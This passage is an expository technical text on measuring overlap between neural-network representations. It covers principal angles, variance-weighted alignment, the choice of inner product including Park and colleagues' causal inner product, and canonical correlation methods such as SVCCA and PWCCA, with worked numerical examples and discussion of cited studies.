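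*Rewriting or Reweighting?* avoids unequal dimensions by cutting the larger basis to the size of the smaller one. Containment then no longer guarantees a score of 1. For example, if one concept's basis is e1 and the other's is e2 followed by e1, cutting the second basis to e2 lowers the score from 1 to 0.

### Weighting directions by variance

Principal angles give every direction in a subspace equal weight, but a concept's data usually vary much more along some directions than others. A variance-weighted overlap measures how much of one concept's variance lies inside the other concept's subspace.

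Suppose concept A has a variance of 9 along e1 and 1 along e2, while concept B has a variance of 1 along e1 and 9 along e3. Their planes share e1 and are otherwise orthogonal, so the unweighted overlap is 0.5. B's plane captures 9/10 of A's variance, since most of that variance lies along e1, but A's plane captures only 1/10 of B's. If each concept's variance were split equally between its two directions, both fractions would equal the unweighted overlap of 0.5.

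The best-known version comes from neuroscience. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another while the animals prepared and then made arm movements towards one of eight targets. The researchers found the top ten principal components of the activity in each phase. Their alignment index is

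tr(DᵀCD) / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₀),

where the columns of D are the ten movement components, C is the covariance matrix of the preparatory activity, and σ₁ to σ₁₀ are the ten largest eigenvalues of C. The numerator is the preparatory variance that the movement components capture. The denominator is the most that any ten dimensions could capture, so the index can reach 1 even if the preparatory activity has more than ten dimensions.

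The index was close to 0 for both monkeys, and lower than for random subspaces drawn to match the overall covariance of the recordings. The same neurons were active in both phases, but their activity lay along nearly orthogonal directions in each. Even so, a linear map from the preparatory activity explained 95 and 97 percent of the variance in the movement activity in the two monkeys. Two sets of activity can therefore be related even when they have low overlap in activation space.

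The index measures only how well the movement components capture preparatory variance, not the reverse. Elsayed and colleagues also report the shares of variance captured in both directions, as does *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*. That paper found the same near-orthogonality in a circuit model and in recordings from two monkeys. Reporting both directions is safer, as the 0.9 and 0.1 in the example show.

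*Keep It CALM* measures a related share called captured energy, which is the squared length of a text embedding's projection onto a subspace divided by the squared length of the embedding. The formula doesn't subtract a mean, so a large component common to all texts can dominate it. Centered kernel alignment does subtract the means, and it weights the directions of both representations by their variance.

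### Overlap between attention heads

Weighting does not always help. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this on the weights of attention heads. Each head reads from the model's running vector through its query, key and value weights and writes back through its output weights. If an earlier head's output subspace overlaps with a later head's query subspace, what the earlier head writes can affect which tokens the later head attends to.

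The established measure of such connections, the Composition Score, is the norm of the product of the two heads' weight matrices, divided by the product of their norms. Yamagiwa and colleagues show that its square is a sum of squared cosines between the heads' singular directions, each weighted by the squared singular values. The projection kernel is the same kind of sum without the weights. For the highest-scoring pairs of heads, about 10 to 100 of the 4,096 terms make up most of the squared Composition Score, while the projection kernel is spread over many more terms.

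The researchers computed both measures for all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small. Their benchmark was a set of 36 heads, out of 144, with known roles in a task where the model must work out which of two named people receives something. They ranked the pairs by each measure and used the area under the precision-recall curve to score how well the top of each ranking picked out these heads. A perfect score is 1, and a random ranking would score about 0.25.

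| Measure | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Composition Score | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Composition Score on the same two matrices | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Linear CKA | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |

The third row is the fairest comparison because its simpler Composition Score uses the same two matrices as the projection kernel and differs only in keeping the singular values. The standard Composition Score also involves each head's other weights. Dropping the singular values helps in all three models, but by less than the gap between the projection kernel and the standard Composition Score. The projection kernel's advantage also depends on the type of connection. For output-to-value connections in GPT-2 small, it scored 0.289 and linear CKA scored 0.409.

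Across all pairs, the projection kernel and the Composition Score rank connections similarly, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 percent on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop comes from the selection, because a pair can qualify by scoring high on only one measure. The drop still matters because researchers usually look only at the top pairs.

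The projection kernel also led to a new finding about head 7 in layer 4, which had unusually high overlap with many earlier and later heads. Inspection showed that this head attends almost entirely to its own position, passing information along. The main weakness of the benchmark is that it covers one task, so a measure loses points for ranking a head highly if that head matters only for other tasks. The three models also all have fewer than a billion parameters.

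### The smallest angle between two quantities

In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the smallest angle to study how vision networks represent two quantities. They showed networks 18,000 images of black and white dots, varying the number of dots from 1 to 30 and the proportion that were white. For each quantity, they averaged the activations at each level and took the leading principal components of these averages as its subspace.

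In all 12 architectures, the smallest angle between the number and proportion subspaces was larger after training on natural images. It rose from 5.8 to 31.6 degrees in AlexNet and from 0.4 to 24.9 degrees in ResNet-50, but only from 18.1 to 18.8 degrees in one other network. AlexNet trained on randomly shuffled labels had an angle of only 1.8 degrees.

These angles still leave a great deal of overlap. The study used one dimension for number in AlexNet, so the single angle fully describes how the subspaces are related, and the overlap score falls from about 0.99 to 0.73. The other 11 networks had two dimensions for each quantity and therefore two angles, but the study reports only the smaller one. If ResNet-50's angles had gone from 0.4 and 80 degrees to 25 and 40, the smaller angle would have risen, but so would the overlap score, from 0.52 to 0.70. The results therefore show that the closest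 directions moved apart, but the subspaces as a whole may not have.

Cho and colleagues then altered the activations of the trained networks to change the smallest angle by up to 15 degrees either way. Linear classifiers retrained on the altered activations read out both quantities about as well as before. But when they removed all variation along one quantity's subspace and tested a fixed classifier for the other, error increased less at larger angles. Both results fit the geometry, since a classifier can separate two quantities at any angle above zero if there is little noise, but removing one subspace deletes a share cos²θ of the squared length of the direction in the other that lies closest to it.

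Factors other than the angle also affect this damage. Training raised AlexNet's angle and reduced the damage to number readout from 3.22 to 1.97 dots, but the damage to proportion readout rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.34 of a step on a seven-step scale.

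## How the choice of inner product changes the angles

The angle between two vectors depends on the inner product, a rule that takes two vectors and gives a number. The standard inner product, uᵀv, multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so a difference of 1 counts the same in every coordinate. But some activation coordinates vary far more than others, so a difference of 1 may be large in one and negligible in another. An inner product that accounts for this generally gives a different angle between the same two directions.

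### The general formula

Any inner product on activation space has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix and vᵀMv is positive for every non-zero v. The ordinary dot product has M = I, the identity matrix. The cosine of the angle between u and v is uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu · vᵀMv).

For two subspaces, let the columns of A and B span them. The columns need not be orthonormal. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of

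(AᵀMA)^(−1/2) AᵀMB (BᵀMB)^(−1/2).

This follows from the ordinary case by a change of coordinates. Let M^(1/2) be the symmetric positive definite matrix whose square is M. Multiplying every vector by M^(1/2) turns uᵀMv into an ordinary dot product. In the new coordinates, the columns of M^(1/2)A(AᵀMA)^(−1/2) are an orthonormal basis of the first subspace, and replacing A with B gives one for the second. The transpose of the first basis matrix times the second is the matrix above.

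The two planes from the earlier example share e1 and meet at 60 degrees under the ordinary inner product. If M is diagonal with entries 1, 1 and 100, the second basis vector of the second plane, 0.5 e2 + 0.866 e3, has squared length 0.25 + 75 = 75.25. Its cosine with e2 is then 0.5/√75.25 = 0.06, and the angle is 87 degrees. If the last entry of M is 0.01 instead, the angle is 10 degrees. The other principal angle is 0 in both cases, because a shared direction is shared under every inner product. The overlap score is 0.625 under the ordinary product, 0.50 when the last entry is 100, and 0.99 when it is 0.01.

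### One pair of directions, three angles

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 1 and 100, so their covariance matrix is Σ = diag(1, 100). Let a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1)/√2.

| Inner product | Cosine of a and b | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, M = I | 1/√2 = 0.71 | 45° |
| Covariance, M = Σ | 1/√101 = 0.10 | 84° |
| Inverse covariance, M = Σ⁻¹ | 1/√1.01 = 0.995 | 6° |

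The ordinary cosine measures the angle between directions in the model's own coordinates and doesn't depend on the data. It is the relevant cosine for projection, for example, because projecting a out of b removes half of b's squared length whatever the variances are.

The covariance is a suitable inner product for vectors used to read a value from the activation, such as the weights of a linear probe. Here a gives the first coordinate, and b gives the sum of both coordinates divided by √2. The second coordinate has ten times the standard deviation of the first, so it dominates the sum, and the two values have a correlation of only 0.10.

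The inverse covariance suits displacements, such as steering vectors, when their size should be measured relative to the normal spread of the data. Adding b moves each coordinate by 0.71, which is 0.71 standard deviations in the first but only 0.07 in the second, so b has nearly the same effect as a.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that probes and displacements are different kinds of object, although software stores both as lists of d numbers. If we divide the second coordinate of every activation by 10, the displacement b becomes (0.71, 0.07), but a probe b must become (0.71, 7.1) to give the same reading. This change of units is a whitening, since both coordinates now have a variance of 1. The ordinary cosine with a is then 0.995 for the displacement and 0.10 for the probe, as in the last two rows of the table.

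Even without a change of units, the angle between two features' probes can differ from the angle between the directions that store them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a model can store two features along non-orthogonal directions and let probes recover both perfectly. Each feature's probe only has to be orthogonal to the other feature's storage direction. If a model stores two features along a and b above, the probes (1, −1) and (0, √2) recover them exactly. The cosine between the storage directions is 0.71, while the cosine between the probes is −0.71.

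### With the covariance, cosines are correlations

The result for M = Σ holds for subspaces as well. Let x be an activation drawn from the data. The list Aᵀx contains what the columns of A read from it, and Bᵀx contains what the columns of B read. The covariance matrix of Aᵀx is AᵀΣA, and the covariances between the two lists form the matrix AᵀΣB. For a direction u = Ay in the first subspace and v = Bz in the second, the cosine is

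yᵀAᵀΣBz / √(yᵀAᵀΣAy · zᵀBᵀΣBz).

The numerator is the covariance between uᵀx and vᵀx, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the cosine is their correlation. The cosine of the first principal angle is therefore the highest correlation between any reading from one subspace and any reading from the other. Perpendicular directions now give uncorrelated readings, so the cosine of each later angle is the highest correlation among readings uncorrelated with the earlier ones. These cosines are the canonical correlations between the two sets of readings.

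Under the covariance inner product, the angles depend on the texts as well as the model. For perpendicular latitude and longitude directions, the covariance cosine is high over the earlier list of coastal towns but 0 over towns scattered evenly across a square region.

Estimating the inverse covariance also requires enough data. The covariance of 500 activations with 4,096 coordinates each has a rank of at most 499, so it has no inverse. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ makes it invertible, but the angles then depend on the size of that multiple.

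### Why training does not settle the matter

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training a model does not single out one inner product as the natural one. At its final layer, a language model turns the text so far into a context vector λ. Each token in the vocabulary has a word vector γ, which is a row of the unembedding matrix, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(λᵀγ). If we replace every γ by Tγ and every λ by (T⁻¹)ᵀλ, where T is any invertible matrix, all the dot products λᵀγ stay the same, and so do the probabilities. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't change either, but the angles between word vectors can change to almost anything.

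Yao and colleagues find the same freedom inside attention heads, where only the dot product of a query and a key matters. The angle between two keys can therefore change without changing the function the model computes. The subspaces that Yamagiwa and colleagues compared avoid this problem because they lie in the model's running vector and stay the same when a head's internal coordinates change.

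Training produces one particular set of weights, and Yao and colleagues accept that the angles it gives are a fact about that model. But they argue that researchers must show the angles are stable across training runs before drawing wider conclusions from them.

### The causal inner product

Training does not determine an inner product, so Park and colleagues choose one based on how concepts relate in meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are causally separable because every combination of the two is possible ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because an English word cannot be changed into French and Russian at once. They define a causal inner product as one that makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

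In this scheme each concept W has two directions. The first, g_W, is the shared direction of differences between word vectors, such as "queen" minus "king" for gender. The second, s_W, is the steering direction, which for gender is the change to the context vector that makes female words more likely without affecting any separable concept. At the final layer, adding s_W changes the score of one word relative to another by the dot product of s_W with the difference between their word vectors. The dot product of s_W must therefore be positive with g_W and zero with g_Z for every separable concept Z. The vector Mg_W meets both conditions, because g_ZᵀMg_W = 0 is the definition of a causal inner product. If there are enough separable concepts to fill the space, no other direction does. The main argument for a causal inner product is that it converts a direction that measures a concept into one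 that controls it.

Finding M by collecting thousands of separable concepts would be impractical, so Park and colleagues estimate it from the vocabulary. They assume that if we draw a token uniformly at random, its values on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Knowing that a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a woman. In symbols, the assumption is

g_WᵀM Cov(γ) Mg_Z = 0.

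With M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, this condition is equivalent to g_WᵀMg_Z = 0. Other choices of M are possible because the assumptions leave d numbers free, one for each of d mutually separable concepts. The paper sets them all to 1 for convenience and gives no principled reason for doing so.

The result is the inverse-covariance product from the earlier example, applied to word vectors instead of activations. For context vectors, the matching product is Cov(γ) itself, because context vectors act on word vectors as probes act on activations. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) instead measures the distance between two context vectors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the word probabilities they produce. For a small change δ in the context vector, this divergence is about half of δᵀCδ, where C is the covariance of the word vectors weighted by their current probabilities. On that view,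 the right inner product varies between contexts and equals Cov(γ) only where all tokens are equally likely.

Park and colleagues tested their causal inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, gender and pairs of languages. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, while related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not. To their surprise, the ordinary inner product did almost as well. It did worse on a few concepts. Word frequency had a high cosine with many separable concepts, and the cosine between English-to-French and French-to-German did not reflect their relation. The practical gain was larger in Gemma-2B, where the ordinary inner product failed to reflect meaning but the causal one still worked.

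They also used Cov(γ)⁻¹g_W to steer LLaMA-2 on gender. After the words "Long live the", the top prediction changed from "king" to "queen", while the relative probability of "king" and "King" stayed the same. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because at the final layer the steering vector's dot products with the word vectors determine the size of each effect.

### Whether whitening produces the orthogonality

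Critics of the causal inner product argue that it makes almost everything orthogonal. Whitening the d-dimensional word vectors gives them equal variance in every direction. If they also have similar lengths, the mean squared cosine between pairs of words must be about 1/d, the same as for random directions. This is true of an untrained model too.

The dispute centres on a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, in which Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derive one vector for each category of words. They predict that, after whitening, the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They tested this on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, mainly in Gemma-2B, and found cosines close to 0.

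In a LessWrong post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reran the analysis with emotions as the categories, and then with five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each. They found the same orthogonality in both cases, and again when they replaced the trained word vectors with random ones.

Arithmetic explains the nonsense result. Suppose the whitened word vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, and each category's vector is the mean of its word vectors. If a parent category has n words, its mean p has a squared length of 1/n. If a child category contains any m of those words, the dot product of its mean c with p is m × (1/m) × (1/n) = 1/n. Hence (c − p)ᵀp = 0 whatever the words mean, and this orthogonality arises because the parent category includes the child's words.

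Park and colleagues ran controls for this. When they shuffled the word vectors among the tokens, the orthogonality persisted, as expected from the arithmetic. They then estimated each category from its own random 70 percent of words, so that the child's sample no longer lay inside the parent's. With shuffled vectors, the orthogonality disappeared, with cosines of around −0.2. The expected cosine is −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.16 for one with a quarter. With the real vectors, the cosines stayed near 0.

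The shuffling controls are good evidence that the result is not entirely an artefact. Different samples of animal words give nearly the same vector, which would not happen with random vectors. Vectors estimated from some of a category's words also picked out its remaining words, and sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" had clearly positive cosines. Both effects disappeared after shuffling. These controls show that word vectors carry meaning, but they don't show that the causal inner product is the right one for measuring it.

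Golechha and colleagues also object that the vectors for joy and sadness come out nearly orthogonal when they should point in opposite directions. This objection is weaker, because the follow-up paper represents the contrast between two categories as the difference between their vectors. Steering from sadness to joy and back therefore doesn't require the two vectors to have a negative cosine.

Near-zero cosines alone remain weak evidence that two concepts are separable, because most pairs of unrelated directions would have them too. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which applies the causal inner product to pairs of language concepts, treats near-zero cosines as a sign of approximate separability, but the larger cosines are more informative.

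### A test on transfer between languages

*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether the causal inner product helps transfer a concept direction from one language to another. They took differences between final-layer activations for pairs of words, whitened the activations using each language's word vectors, and rotated one language's space onto the other's. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening beat plain rotation 50.3 percent of the time. Whitening with a fake covariance matrix, which had the same variances along random directions, beat plain rotation 51.0 percent of the time.

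The test by Acharya and colleagues provides little evidence about the causal inner product, although they conclude from it that the specific directions in the covariance matrix contribute nothing measurable. Both versions of whitening raised the cosine with the target direction by only about 0.001, so there was almost no benefit to explain. Acharya and colleagues also multiplied activations by the inverse square root of the covariance, which is correct for word vectors. Activations are context vectors, which should be multiplied by the square root itself, so the test amplified the directions that the causal inner product shrinks.

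A second finding of the study fits the theory better. In most of the models, activation differences lay mostly along directions in which word vectors vary little. Differences between word vectors, in the four models tested, tended to lie along high-variance directions. The relation s_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹g_W would produce this contrast, because the inverse covariance enlarges low-variance components. The support is indirect, since the activations came from words shown on their own, and the activation at "queen" is used to predict the next word rather than "queen" itself.

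The estimate from the unembedding matrix applies only to the final layer, and Park and colleagues leave open the geometry of earlier layers. For the weekday plane in an early layer of Mistral 7B, the practical options are the ordinary inner product and one defined by the covariance of the activations or its inverse.

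## Canonical correlation, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes two sets of features for the same examples and finds linear combinations of each set that correlate as strongly as possible. It works in sample space, so unlike principal angles in activation space, it can compare layers of different models.

### Canonical correlations are cosines

We run the same n texts through two models and store the first model's activations in a matrix X with p columns and the second's in a matrix Y with q columns, with one row per text. We then subtract each column's mean so that every column sums to zero. A list of p weights, w, combines the columns of X into one list of n values, Xw, and a list of q weights, v, combines the columns of Y into Yv.

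The first canonical correlation, ρ₁, is the highest correlation between any Xw and any Yv. The second, ρ₂, is the highest correlation between a new pair of combinations, each uncorrelated with the first combination from the same matrix. Continuing this way gives min(p, q) correlations if the columns of each matrix are linearly independent. The combinations are called canonical variables.

This is the definition of principal angles, applied to sample space. The correlation between two lists with a mean of zero is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. This is the cosine of the angle between them, so uncorrelated lists are perpendicular. As w varies, Xw covers the column space of X, the span of its columns. The canonical correlations are therefore the cosines of the principal angles between the two column spaces. Björck and Golub give them as an important application of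 their method. Pezeshki, Scharf and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical canonical correlation analysis in subspaces*, show that the same holds when there are too few samples for the covariance matrices to have full rank.

The calculation is also the same as before. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, where the columns of Q_X and Q_Y are orthonormal bases of the two column spaces. Both column spaces lie in the same n-dimensional sample space, so X and Y can have different widths and come from different models. The covariance inner product gives the same correlations when both sets of readings come from one activation space.

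Here is an example with four texts and two neurons from each model:

| Text | x1 | x2 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −6 | −7 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

No neuron in the first model has a correlation above 0.6 with a neuron in the second. But y1 − y2 equals x1, so the first canonical correlation is ρ₁ = 1. The remaining combinations are x2 and y2, since both are perpendicular to x1, and their correlation is ρ₂ = 0.6.

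Multiplying X by any invertible p by p matrix A leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, because XA has the same column space as X. Raghu and colleagues consider this invariance desirable for neural networks. If the next layer multiplies X by weights W, a network with activations XA and weights A⁻¹W computes the same output.

### Mean and mean-squared summaries

With m = min(p, q), the two standard summaries are

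mean correlation = (ρ₁ + … + ρₘ)/m,

mean squared correlation = (ρ₁² + … + ρₘ²)/m = ‖Q_XᵀQ_Y‖²_F / m.

For the four texts they are 0.8 and 0.68. The mean squared correlation is the overlap score of the two column spaces. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that statisticians also call this mean Yanai's GCD measure, and that several statistics packages report the sum of the squared correlations as Pillai's trace.

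Other summaries emphasise the strongest correlations. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* reports the first canonical correlation alongside the mean when it compares language models. The first correlation can be high when only one combination matches, a limitation it shares with the smallest angle. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) adds up the Fisher z-transforms of the correlations, ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). A correlation of 0.99 contributes 2.65 and a correlation of 0.5 contributes 0.55, so one near-perfect match counts for almost as much as five moderate ones. The sum has no upper limit and grows with the number of components.

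### Layers wider than the number of examples

In the four-text example, any two neurons from one model and any two from another would have given ρ₁ = 1, as long as each pair spanned a plane, so the correlation of 1 is not evidence that the two models are similar. Four numbers that sum to zero have only three degrees of freedom, and two planes through the origin in a three-dimensional space always share a line. In general, n centred examples leave n − 1 dimensions, so at least p + q − (n − 1) canonical correlations equal 1 whenever this number is positive.

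Kornblith and colleagues prove that the problem affects every score with the same invariance as CCA. Suppose s(X, Z) is a similarity score that stays the same when we replace X by XA, for any invertible A. Let X and Y be two n by p matrices of rank n, which requires p to be at least n. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. The proof has four steps:

1. The rows of X are n linearly independent vectors in a p-dimensional space. Choose a basis of the p − n dimensions perpendicular to all of them, and add its vectors to X as extra rows. The result, X′, is a square matrix with independent rows, so it has an inverse. Extend Y to Y′ in the same way.
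2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This is a product of invertible matrices, so A is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
3. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y.
4. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Once a layer is at least as wide as the number of examples, n, a linear map can turn its activations into those of any other such layer. A score that is invariant to linear maps therefore rates the two as identical. Centring the columns reduces the rank to at most n − 1, but the result still holds because any two centred matrices of rank n − 1 have the same column space.

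If a layer has 4,096 coordinates and we record its activations on 500 prompts, the centred activations will normally have rank 499. All 499 canonical correlations with any other layer of this kind then equal 1, even if the other layer belongs to a different model or to an untrained network with random weights.

Smaller layers have a milder form of the same problem. Two sets of 300 features on 500 prompts have at least 101 canonical correlations equal to 1. Two layers with 4,096 coordinates each need at least 8,193 prompts to avoid forced correlations of 1, and many more to keep chance from inflating the correlations. *001 Introduction*, a tutorial on the SVCCA code, explains that with only as many examples as neurons, CCA will probably find combinations that correlate highly on those examples but not on new ones. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some image networks have layers with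 more neurons than there are training images, so even the whole training set is too small for them.

Projecting the activations onto a small concept subspace first avoids the problem. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of a ten-dimensional concept subspace, XU has 500 rows and ten columns. Two such matrices have ten-dimensional column spaces in a 499-dimensional space, so none of their canonical correlations has to be 1. The score is still invariant to linear maps within the ten dimensions, but not to maps that mix in the other 4,086.

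However, the concept subspace has to come from different prompts than the ones used for the comparison. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels on 500 prompts exactly. If researchers fit such a probe in each of two models and then compare the readings on the same 500 prompts, both sets of readings will equal the labels, and their correlation will be 1 even if neither model represents the concept.

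*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this approach within one model, comparing a subspace that predicts the model's calibration with one that predicts the confidence it states in words. The study first reduced the activations to 200 principal components, which kept more than 96 percent of the variance. It then found ten directions for each quantity by repeated regression, with separate questions for training and testing. The principal angles between the two subspaces were nearly as large as those between random subspaces.

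The study also ran CCA on five-dimensional projections of each subspace. The highest canonical correlation in any layer was 0.40, and most layers peaked between 0.23 and 0.36. The paper concludes that the shared structure is negligible. A correlation of 0.40 means that the best-matched readings share 16 percent of their variance, so "weak" would be more accurate for that layer.

### SVCCA

Like principal angles in activation space, CCA ignores variance, so a combination of neurons that barely varies, and may be mostly noise, counts as much as any other. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, removes the low-variance directions first. The idea of running principal component analysis before CCA was not new. Ramírez García and Hasija (2016), in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*,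 describe it as the common approach when samples are scarce. SVCCA has four steps:

1. Collect the activations of both layers on the same examples, and centre the columns.
2. Decompose each matrix as UΣVᵀ, and keep the leading components until they account for 99 percent of the variance.
3. Run CCA on the components that remain. The columns of U are already orthonormal, so the canonical correlations are the singular values of U_XᵀU_Y, with only the retained columns in each matrix.
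4. Average the correlations over the smaller number of retained components.

Suppose two layers each have 200 dimensions. They share 50, and the other 150 in each are unrelated, low-variance noise. Leaving aside chance correlations, plain CCA gives a mean of 50/200 = 0.25. If step 2 removes the noise, the mean rises to 1.

Raghu and colleagues give a slightly different example to justify step 2. They compare a 50-dimensional layer with two 200-dimensional layers that both contain its 50 dimensions. The remaining 150 dimensions are noise in one layer and useful features in the other. The decomposition distinguishes the two wide layers, because it keeps about 50 components of the noisy one and 200 of the other. But the final average is 1 for both, because it divides by the smaller dimension, 50.

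### What Raghu and colleagues found

Their main experiments used networks that sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They trained a convolutional network twice from different random starting points and used SVCCA to find the directions in each layer that matched best between the two runs. They then projected a layer's output onto the top few directions and measured the network's accuracy without retraining it. In a layer of 512 neurons, the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. It took far more than 25 neurons to do as well, whether they were chosen at random or for being the most active.

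The researchers conclude that each shared direction is spread over at least five neurons on average. When they kept only the 100 neurons most closely tied to the top 20 directions, the network was less accurate than when they kept the 20 directions themselves.

A network with ten classes computes its ten output scores from at most ten directions of its last hidden layer, so most of that layer's 512 dimensions could not affect the answer. This makes the figure of 25 directions less surprising. The more informative result is that SVCCA found directions that matter for the task without using the labels, by comparing two training runs and keeping what they had in common.

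In the second experiment, Raghu and colleagues compared every layer at many points during training with every layer of the finished network. In both a convolutional and a residual network, layers near the input reached their final form first and later layers followed, apart from the very top ones. This led the researchers to try "freeze training", which stops updating the layers one by one, starting with those nearest the input. The method saved computation and, averaged over ten runs, seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

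They also used CCA to trace where a network recognises particular classes. In a residual network trained on the larger ImageNet dataset, they compared each layer with the network's output score for one class. The score is a single number for each input, so there is only one canonical correlation, which is the correlation between the score and its best linear prediction from the layer. This correlation rose at earlier layers for fire trucks than for four dog breeds. The breeds formed two pairs of similar-looking dogs, and the curves within each pair were nearly identical.

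### How the cut-off changes the score

The SVCCA score can depend heavily on how much variance step 2 keeps. Suppose two layers of 100 neurons each share 10 directions that hold 95 percent of each layer's variance, while the other 90 directions are unrelated and split the remaining 5 percent equally. A cut-off of 95 percent keeps only the shared directions, so the score is 1. A cut-off of 99 percent also keeps 72 unrelated directions, which lowers the score to 10/82, or about 0.12, again ignoring chance correlations.

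The original paper defines the cut-off inconsistently. The main text refers to 99 percent of the variance, but the appendix formula keeps 99 percent of the sum of the singular values. Variance is proportional to the squares of the singular values, so the two rules can keep very different numbers of components. If the singular values of a 512-neuron layer fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the main-text rule keeps 54 and the appendix rule keeps 479. Pasad's thesis, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), defines the cut-off with the squares.

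The cut-off also changes which transformations leave the score unchanged. Stretching one coordinate of a layer can move that coordinate into the retained components and push others out. If a single coordinate holds 99 percent of a layer's variance, SVCCA reduces the layer to one component. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) therefore lists SVCCA as invariant only to rotations, reflections, shifts, and scaling of all coordinates by the same factor.

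The width theorem does not strictly apply to SVCCA, because SVCCA lacks full linear invariance. But the same problem arises if SVCCA keeps too many components. If two layers each need 300 components to reach 99 percent of the variance on 500 prompts, at least 101 of their canonical correlations still equal 1. Comparing the number of retained components with the number of examples is therefore essential.

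### Projection-weighted CCA

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the hard cut-off with a weighted average. They started by comparing layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network had reached its final accuracy.

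Morcos and colleagues compared each layer early in training with the same layer halfway through to see which directions were still changing. They then followed the 100 directions that matched best and the 100 that matched worst. The best-matched directions remained stable for the rest of training, while the worst-matched ones soon became uncorrelated with their earlier values. The researchers interpret the first group as signal and the second as noise that the network doesn't need. A plain average of the correlations counts both groups equally, so it understates the similarity of the signal.

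Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives each canonical correlation a weight according to how much of the original layer its canonical variable accounts for. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical variable of X, rescaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the j-th column of X. Then

αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢᵀxⱼ|,

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ.

In the four-text example, the canonical variables of X are x1/2 and x2/2. Both weights are 2, so PWCCA equals the plain mean of the canonical correlations, 0.8. If x1 were three times as large, the weights would be 6 and 2, and PWCCA would rise to (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.6)/8 = 0.9. The canonical correlations and their plain mean would stay the same.

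PWCCA also depends on which layer supplies the weights. With weights from Y, the first canonical variable has weight 2 and the second has weight 20, because both neurons of Y consist mostly of y2. The score is then (2 × 1 + 20 × 0.6)/22 = 0.64 instead of 0.8. Both values are valid, so a paper that reports PWCCA should specify which layer supplied the weights or average the two scores.

Rotating a layer's coordinates can also change the score, because each weight is a sum of absolute dot products with individual neurons. If we replace y1 and y2 by (y1 + y2)/√2 and (y1 − y2)/√2, the score with weights from Y moves from 0.64 to 0.67. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the dot products and the correlations removes this dependence. The formula then gives the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains.

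### The signal-and-noise simulation

Morcos and colleagues tested the weights on artificial data with a known right answer. They generated activations for a layer of 200 neurons on 2,000 examples. Between 20 and 199 of the neurons carried random signals, and the rest carried noise of lower magnitude. For the second layer, they rotated the same signals and added fresh noise, so the two layers shared all of their signal but none of their noise.

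As the proportion of signal neurons fell, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the shared structure. SVCCA did better, and PWCCA remained the most stable of the three.

The result depends on the assumption that shared directions have high variance and unshared ones have low variance. Morcos and colleagues defend this by pointing out that networks usually still work after researchers delete their smallest weights. The assumption is less safe for a single concept, because two models might both represent it along low-variance directions. A comparison of whole layers would then give the concept little weight, however well the two representations matched.

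Morcos and colleagues then used PWCCA to compare five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five trained with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising the images. Early layers were about equally similar in all the networks. In later layers, the networks with correct labels were more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks resembled one another no more than they resembled the networks with correct labels. Plain CCA showed the same broad pattern but did not show a rise in similarity among the networks with correct labels in the last two layers.

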